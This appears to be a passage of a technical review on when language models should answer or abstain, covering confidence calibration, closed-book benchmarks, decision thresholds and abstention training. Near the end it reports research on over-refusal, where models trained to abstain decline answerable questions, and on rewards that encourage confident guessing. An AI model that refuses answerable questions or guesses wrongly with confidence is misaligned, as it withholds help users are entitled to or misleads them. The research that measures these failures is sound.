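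Other studies find the same link between frequency and accuracy. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small open model called nanochat on questions without giving it documents to read. The model was more than twice as accurate when over 50 training documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. Frequency seems to matter less when the model has a document to read. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and found no clear relationship between how common the original names were and how much accuracy fell after the replacement.

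Exact searches of a training corpus can undercount. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that they miss any copy with different punctuation or a curly quotation mark, and that the index it used omits the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining. A count of one therefore means "at least once", and a count of zero can also mean that the search service was down. People and places can also have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy rises both with mentions of the entity under any name and with mentions of the particular name in the question, so an evaluator should count both.

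### Where stated confidence comes from

Open training data also let researchers study which texts influence a model's stated confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) retrieved two sets of ten training examples for each question. One set resembled the question and the model's answer, and the other resembled the request for a confidence rating and the model's reply. The researchers estimated each example's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on the actual exchange.

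The examples about the subject were more influential in about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The evidence for this is indirect. Leaving the confidence rating out of the calculation hardly changed the results. The paper presents this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the method's results barely depend on the rating it is supposed to explain. The method may mostly detect which examples resemble the wording of the prompt.

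### Invented people and recent events

An evaluator who invents a person knows that the model's training data contains nothing about them, even without access to that data. The right response to "Where did she study?" is then that no such person is known. The evaluator should search for the name first, because invented names often belong to real people. The test also needs control questions that the model can answer, such as questions about obscure real people.

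Real people with a small public record make a harder test, because some of the facts are available. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, instead of 2001). Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so he could check each claim they made. Several invented nothing, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One biography is a small sample, but it shows that models can avoid filling such gaps with invented facts.

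A model can't have read about events that happened after its training ended, but it may still be able to infer the answers to questions about them. OLMo 2 chose the right option for about 44% of later events, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though the filter had removed every question that any of the three models had answered as an open question. Seeing plausible options probably helped. An open question with many possible answers, such as one about the exact result of a match, leaves less room for inference. The evaluator must also make sure that the model can't search the web.

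### Signs of familiarity inside the model

Earlier tests used classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect whether a supplied passage answers a question. For answers from memory, researchers have looked for a signal that a name is familiar to the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

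*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that are active almost only on names the model has learned about, and others that are active almost only on names it hasn't. Strengthening the "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent facts about him, so the feature affects whether the model answers.

A model can be familiar with a name without having learned the fact in question. A model trained on many of Adam Kalai's papers should be familiar with his name, which could make it more likely to state a birthday for him that it never saw in training. An evaluator should therefore include obscure questions about famous people as well as questions about unknown people.

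Some internal signals of refusal also mostly reflect how refusals are worded. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) discusses the idea that a model abstains by default and that signs of a familiar name suppress this response. In that study, the activation pattern that separates refusals from wrong answers broke down mostly into features for polite, hedging or apologetic wording. Only one of these features produced the opening word that made the model refuse. The study found no feature that marked invented answers.

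### The paired-answer test

A model may give heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is fair, but a model that gives 0.5 each to "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is missing a fact. Although the confidence is the same in both cases, *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell them apart.

Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while predicting the other. Seeing one toss of a fair coin doesn't help the model predict the next, but seeing one expert name a country's capital lets it predict what a second expert will say. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

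When the trained model faces a new question, it proposes an answer y, and the evaluator presents y back to it as if an expert had given it. Let p be the probability of y beforehand and q the probability that a second expert would also say y. Two numbers follow:

V = p(q − p),  C = p/q.

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V is the expected squared difference between its probability and the true one. On average, the chance that the real process would never give the answer y is at most 1 − C.

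| Question | p | q | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Will a biased coin land heads, if it favours one unknown side 90% of the time? | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia, if the model is torn between two cities? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For the biased coin, the true probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both are 0.4 away from the model's estimate, so the squared difference is 0.16. Heads is always possible with this coin, so the 39% limit on impossible answers is correct but loose. For the capital, the limit is exact because the proposed answer is wrong half the time.

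The test also helps when there are many true ways to answer. Johnson and colleagues trained a small model to make statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". A true statement can have a low probability because many other statements are also true. If the model knows the digit, seeing a statement once doesn't make it more likely the second time, so C stays near 1. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C. Filtering by C let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by agreement in meaning. A few malformed statements produced values of C in the thousands, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

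An evaluator can't run this test on an ordinary chatbot. Pagadala and colleagues found that models nearly always repeat an earlier answer when they receive no new evidence, and this copying would look like ignorance even if the question were about a fair coin flip. The model must first be trained on pairs of independent real answers to the same question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained with only one real answer per question can estimate its total uncertainty but can't separate missing knowledge from chance. Most web text doesn't contain pairs like this, so the method is probably limited to subjects where developers can collect paired answers.

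### The strength of clinical evidence

A claim from memory can be true but poorly supported, as when a single small trial happens to get the right result. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether models register the difference between truth and support. He gave 22 open models short medical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. He trained a classifier to read the grade from each model's activations and separately asked the models to state it.

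| Measure | Classifier on activations | Grade the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 47% | 22% |
| Median rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 |

Always answering "low" would score 48.5%, slightly more than the classifier, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Random guessing among four grades would score only 25%, and against that baseline the classifier appears to do well and the models badly. The correlation and the classifier's median AUROC of 0.72 are better evidence than accuracy, because neither rewards always giving the same grade. The comparison between the classifier and the models also leaves out six models that gave no usable grades without examples.

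Tayebi Arasteh's controls show that most of the signal comes from vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only the words of the claims reached an AUROC of 0.79, and adding the activations didn't improve it for any of the 22 models. When he trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. On new clinical topics, the median AUROC was 0.58. Results there ranged from below chance to perfect, depending on which source supplied the claims.

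The models' poor stated grades are also hard to interpret. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of clinical trials, which were graded relative to one another. Trials in the top band for rigour counted as moderate evidence, those in the middle band as low and those in the bottom band as very low. A one-sentence finding doesn't show how its trial ranked against the others, and a model given only that sentence might reasonably grade a randomised trial as strong evidence. The study shows that users shouldn't rely on the grades these models state, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their stated grades don't reflect.

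### Closed-book benchmarks in late 2026

Closed-book benchmarks ask factual questions without providing documents or search. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining leaves the score unchanged and guessing raises it on average only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly.

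Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with 79% right answers and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% were wrong. The table compares it with two earlier models on the original version, using figures Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September. The shares of wrong answers and the last column follow from the published rates.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
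|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so their net scores were equal. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked Fable 5.1 higher. Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers, and an easier test can't explain this, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Even so, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

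A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is next at 8%. On the original version in September, Artificial Analysis listed a one-billion-parameter model first, at 1%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that, among models with public weights, accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size. This may be because larger models retain more of the facts that appear rarely in their training data. In OLMo 2, accuracy on names that appeared only once rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 68% with 32 billion.

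## Deciding when the model should answer

Once an evaluator knows how often a model is right at each level of confidence, someone has to decide how confident the model must be before it answers. The right threshold depends on how much a right answer helps, how much harm a wrong one does, and what happens if the model abstains.

### The confidence threshold

Let a right answer be worth R, a wrong answer cost C, and an abstention be worth A. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth pR − (1 − p)C on average. That is more than A when

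p > (A + C) / (R + C).

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above a threshold of 4/5, or 80%. At exactly 80%, every five answers include, on average, four right ones that earn four points and a wrong one that loses four. If abstaining scores −0.5, perhaps because the user then has to wait for a specialist, the threshold drops to 3.5/5, or 70%.

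A benchmark designer can choose a confidence threshold t for answering and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 4 for 80% and 9 for 90%. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects this scoring to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to classify a case.

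The choice of penalty can change a ranking. Artificial Analysis uses a net score that implies a threshold of 50%, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 tied on it. With a penalty of 4, Fable 5 would score −22.6 and Fable 5.1 −28.0, both worse than a model that always abstains. The two models might have abstained more if the prompt had stated that penalty.

Above the threshold, answering is better than abstaining, but getting more evidence may be better still. The tired woman whose file lacks a ferritin result has an 85% chance of having iron deficiency, so answering now earns 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points on average. If the model waits for the test instead, the result is low for 81 in 100 such women. The model answers "iron deficiency" for these 81 and is right 80 times, which earns 76 points. For the other 19, its best answer has only a 74% chance of being right, so it abstains. Waiting therefore earns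 an average of 0.76 points, and the test is worth ordering if the penalty for ordering it is less than 0.51 points.

A test result that couldn't change the decision has no value by this calculation. Readers can't tell from the confidence number alone whether a result could change the decision, because the number leaves out what the missing evidence might show.

### How miscalibration breaks the rule

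The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the model provides only its confidence. Given only the newborn's history, Qwen3.5-9B had a confidence of 0.96. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.80 points per answer. Its success rate was 0.20, so it would lose an average of 3 points per answer. An underconfident model misses points by declining questions it should answer. If it reports 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, it misses an average of half a point on every question it declines.

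When a model consistently errs in one direction, the evaluator can move the threshold to compensate. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) does this for its comparison methods. It tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on separate development questions and keeps the one with the fewest abstention errors. An evaluator who has set a penalty for errors should instead keep the threshold with the highest average score.

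Changing the confidence threshold for answering can't help if the model is more confident without the evidence it needs than with it. On the question about the Dutch reaching New Zealand, the model was slightly less confident with the deciding fact than without it, so any threshold that let it answer with the fact would also let it answer without the fact.

### An instruction in the prompt

A developer can place the decision in any of four places.

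| Place | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only access to the model | The model may not apply the threshold |
| Check before the answer | A confidence signal and labelled cases | It can't catch a mistake in the answer itself |
| Check on the finished answer | At least one more call or a second model | It costs a full answer even when the system withholds it |
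| Training the answering model | The weights and suitable training data | The behaviour may not carry over to other prompts and subjects |

Instructions are easy to add and often help, as the safety prompt did for every model that Handler and colleagues tested. Models are much worse at applying a particular threshold or penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering, so their average scores on hard benchmarks fell below zero. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing. In one analysis by Kumaran and colleagues, a model that was 80% confident was undecided about answering at an instructed threshold of about 67%, when it should have been undecided at 80%.

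Worked examples in the prompt can be more effective than a rule. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) showed models five examples, one of them unanswerable. Qwen2.5-3B then declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but the 7B version didn't improve, going from 47.2% to 45.9%.

### A check before the answer

A small local scorer like the one Chen and colleagues built can cheaply flag insufficient passages before the model answers. Li and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to predict its own success. Their method, SuffiCE, has four steps:

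1. Sample ten answers from each evidence state and record the success rate, p̂. The answering model stays fixed.
2. Show the copy the same evidence and ask whether it is sufficient, with "A" meaning answer now and "S" meaning seek more.
3. Read the scores ℓ_A and ℓ_S that the copy gives these two tokens, and calculate its confidence, c = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)).
4. Adjust the copy to reduce the loss −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c).

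If two of the ten answers are right, the loss is 2.58 at a confidence of 0.96 and reaches its minimum, 0.50, at a confidence of 0.20. Ten answers give a noisy estimate of the true probability of success, but the noise averages out over many states, so the expected loss is lowest when the confidence equals that probability.

Each training set had only 140 to 200 problems, shown with different combinations of evidence. Across four models and three datasets, the Brier score was 20 to 60% lower than with the untrained confidence and 5 to 28% lower than with Platt scaling. On chain questions that lacked only the final paragraph, average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.16, much closer to the success rate of 0.06.

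These are the results for the newborn with Hirschsprung disease:

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 80%, the untrained model would answer in all four states, while the trained model would request more evidence until it had the biopsy result. The trained model is still too confident with the history alone, but its confidence there is below the threshold, so the error no longer affects the decision.

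Training on partial evidence mattered. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B only on complete files, for the same number of steps. On the emergency admissions in MIMIC, this copy's Brier score was 0.130, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.124, while SuffiCE's was 0.098. On the other two datasets, training on complete files improved the score a lot, but only to about the level of Platt scaling. A model trained only on complete files can learn which problems are hard, but it gets no examples of how a missing fact affects its chances of answering correctly.

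The checker can be a different model from the one that answers. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates predicted them at least as well as a trained copy of Kimi did, measured by Brier score. But all the answering models ran without reasoning, so a developer who turns reasoning on would have to measure the success rates again.

### A check on the finished answer

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a checker for short factual answers. Qwen3-14B gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a copy of it learned to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. With thresholds of 65% and 85%, the checker released answers to 30.9% of new questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on calibrated P(True) released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of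 those were wrong. They also trained the answering model itself to abstain and found no consistent gain, but they used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence about larger training runs.

Feng and colleagues built a more elaborate system for their benchmark of diagnoses that unfold one finding at a time. Beforehand, a language model collects findings from published case reports that distinguish diseases doctors easily confuse. As each new finding arrives, the system retrieves the relevant entries, and the diagnosing model either waits or proposes a diagnosis. A separate model call then reviews the proposal. The review must explain why the evidence favours this diagnosis over the others, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the supporting findings. For the newborn, it should point out that nothing yet rules out other causes of a blockage. A program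 checks that the quotations appear word for word in the patient's record. The system submits the diagnosis only if the review accepts it, identifies no missing information that could change it, and passes the quotation check.

Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points in five models, with missing answers counted as errors. These gains could therefore reflect fewer wrong answers, fewer missing answers, or both. The table separates the two and adds a score per 100 cases, calculated from the published percentages, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one.

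| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 36.4% → 22.0% | 2.7% → 2.4% | −84.7 → −12.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 17.8% → 30.3% | 39.3% → 1.3% | −28.3 → −52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 31.1% | 16.4% → 6.0% | −79.9 → −61.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 34.5% → 19.1% | 5.3% → 2.9% | −77.8 → +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 6.0% → 6.3% | 59.8% → 8.4% | +10.2 → +60.1 |

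Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gain because it had been waiting too long to answer, and it gave about as many wrong answers as before. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.5 points of accuracy but also gave many more wrong answers. It would do worse with the system than without it if the penalty for a wrong answer were four times the reward for a right one. Every case in this benchmark eventually contains enough evidence, so never answering is a failure, but in a clinic it is usually less harmful than a wrong diagnosis.

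The reference material reduced premature answers more than the reviewer did. In a test on 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 52.5% with neither component, 47.0% with only the reviewer, 19.5% with only the reference material and 15.0% with both. A second opinion from the same model seems to add little without new information about what distinguishes the candidates.

### Training the model to decide

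Ideally, a user could state a confidence threshold in the prompt and a trained model would follow it. Earlier attempts failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A common training method samples several replies to a question, scores them, and adjusts each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose half the replies abstain and half are wrong. A wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%, but after the adjustment it counts as −1 in both cases. The model therefore gets the same signal whatever the threshold.

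He and colleagues dropped the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds during training so that the largest penalties wouldn't outweigh everything else. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This is clear progress, since the earlier method had produced no response to the target. But 81% is well short of 90%, and with the matching penalty of 9, each answer would lose 0.9 points on average.

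Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence q along with its answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which scores p² on average. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model cannot raise its average score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, it sometimes could, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

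Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the needed paragraphs removed. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

Liang and colleagues directly reward a model for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question. That response earns 0.3, and correctly naming the missing information earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. With this training, their 3-billion-parameter model correctly named the missing information on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. The rewards teach the model to notice when a question lacks information, but they also encourage it to guess when it doesn't know the answer, because a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher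 than "I don't know".

Aggarwal used ordinary fine-tuning on example replies to 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases include a panel of useless indicators. He paired these with cases whose panel does settle the question, so that the model couldn't learn to decline whenever it saw a panel. The trained 3-billion-parameter model committed to an answer on none of the 40 stock questions, even with the full panel. The twelve larger models had committed 54.0% of the time with that panel. With 40 questions, the trained model's true commitment rate could still be as high as 9%.

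The training failed under a prompt that asked only for a decision and a probability. None of the 288 replies contained reasoning, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. Most runs still rarely gave a definite probability for unpredictable questions, but they often asked for a web search, which couldn't provide the answer. One run, trained on 516 of the cases, gave a definite probability for all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with a full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the model needs space to reason. This fits the drop in accuracy but can't be the whole explanation, because the stock-question prompt asked for its one sentence of reasoning after the decision, too late to affect it.

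His example replies also used only two probabilities, 10% and 90%. Under the restrictive format, the model's stated confidence on answerable questions averaged 84.0%, but it was right 57.2% of the time.

### Over-refusal, new subjects and later training

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it should answer. The results of Liang and colleagues show how much this varies between methods, with Youden's J calculated from their percentages:

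| Model | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | J | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.09 | 48.8% |
| Reward training, no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 0.46 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, full penalty | 68.1% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 0.54 | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 0.51 | 70.8% |

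The penalty for needless refusals mostly made the model answer more often. Accuracy on answerable questions rose, but the model did not get much better at telling the two kinds of question apart, so J barely changed. The larger model with five examples in its prompt scored higher than the reward-trained model on both J and accuracy, so a developer should try prompting a stronger model before training a small one.

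Confidence scores trained on one subject are often poorly calibrated on another, though they still partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC and tested it on MedQA, then did the reverse. In both cases AUROC was higher than the untrained model's, but confidence stayed near the success rate on the training data. The model trained on MedQA was underconfident on MIMIC, and its Brier score of 0.167 was worse than the untrained model's 0.124. Platt scaling on a fresh set of labelled cases could correct the overall level of confidence. Terven and colleagues moved their checker from TriviaQA to another set of factual questions without refitting it, and it scored below a model that always abstains. In Damani and colleagues' tests, calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on six other datasets.

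Later training could also undo a model's ability to abstain. None of these experiments tested this directly by training a model to abstain, continuing with ordinary training and measuring abstention again, but the nearest evidence suggests a real risk. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers on HotpotQA raised the calibration error on other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. When Liang and colleagues trained a model without unanswerable questions, it declined only 4.4% of such questions, fewer than before training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 also abstained less after training on problems with checkable answers. Developers should therefore rerun the abstention tests after every update, including updates meant to improve something else.

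### A protocol and what to report

1. Set the values of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and calculate the threshold before seeing any results.
2. Build matched cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and keep all versions of a question together when dividing them into development and test sets.
3. Use the development set to choose a confidence signal, calibrate it and fix the threshold.
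4. Run the test set with the prompt, tools and output format that users will have. Include removal tests, full-information checks and irrelevant additions.
5. Compare the average score with those of always answering, always abstaining and a plain instruction to abstain when unsure.
6. Repeat the test on a new subject, with a different output format, and after each update.

At a minimum, the evaluator should report:

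- the three values and the threshold
- the model version, the full prompt, and whether reasoning and search were on
- who judged the evidence sufficient, and how often a second judge agreed
- the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unreadable replies, separately for sufficient and insufficient evidence
- the average score, the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers
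- calibration, and how well changes in confidence match changes in the success rate
- the number of cases, samples and training runs, with intervals for the main results

The separate counts are easy to leave out. In this invented example, the threshold is 80%:

| Evidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 78 | 4 | 18 | 95% | +0.62 |
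| Insufficient | 6 | 10 | 84 | 38% | −0.34 |
| Both | 84 | 14 | 102 | 86% | +0.14 |

The model would score higher if it abstained whenever the evidence is insufficient, even though its combined accuracy of 86% is above the threshold and its combined score is positive.
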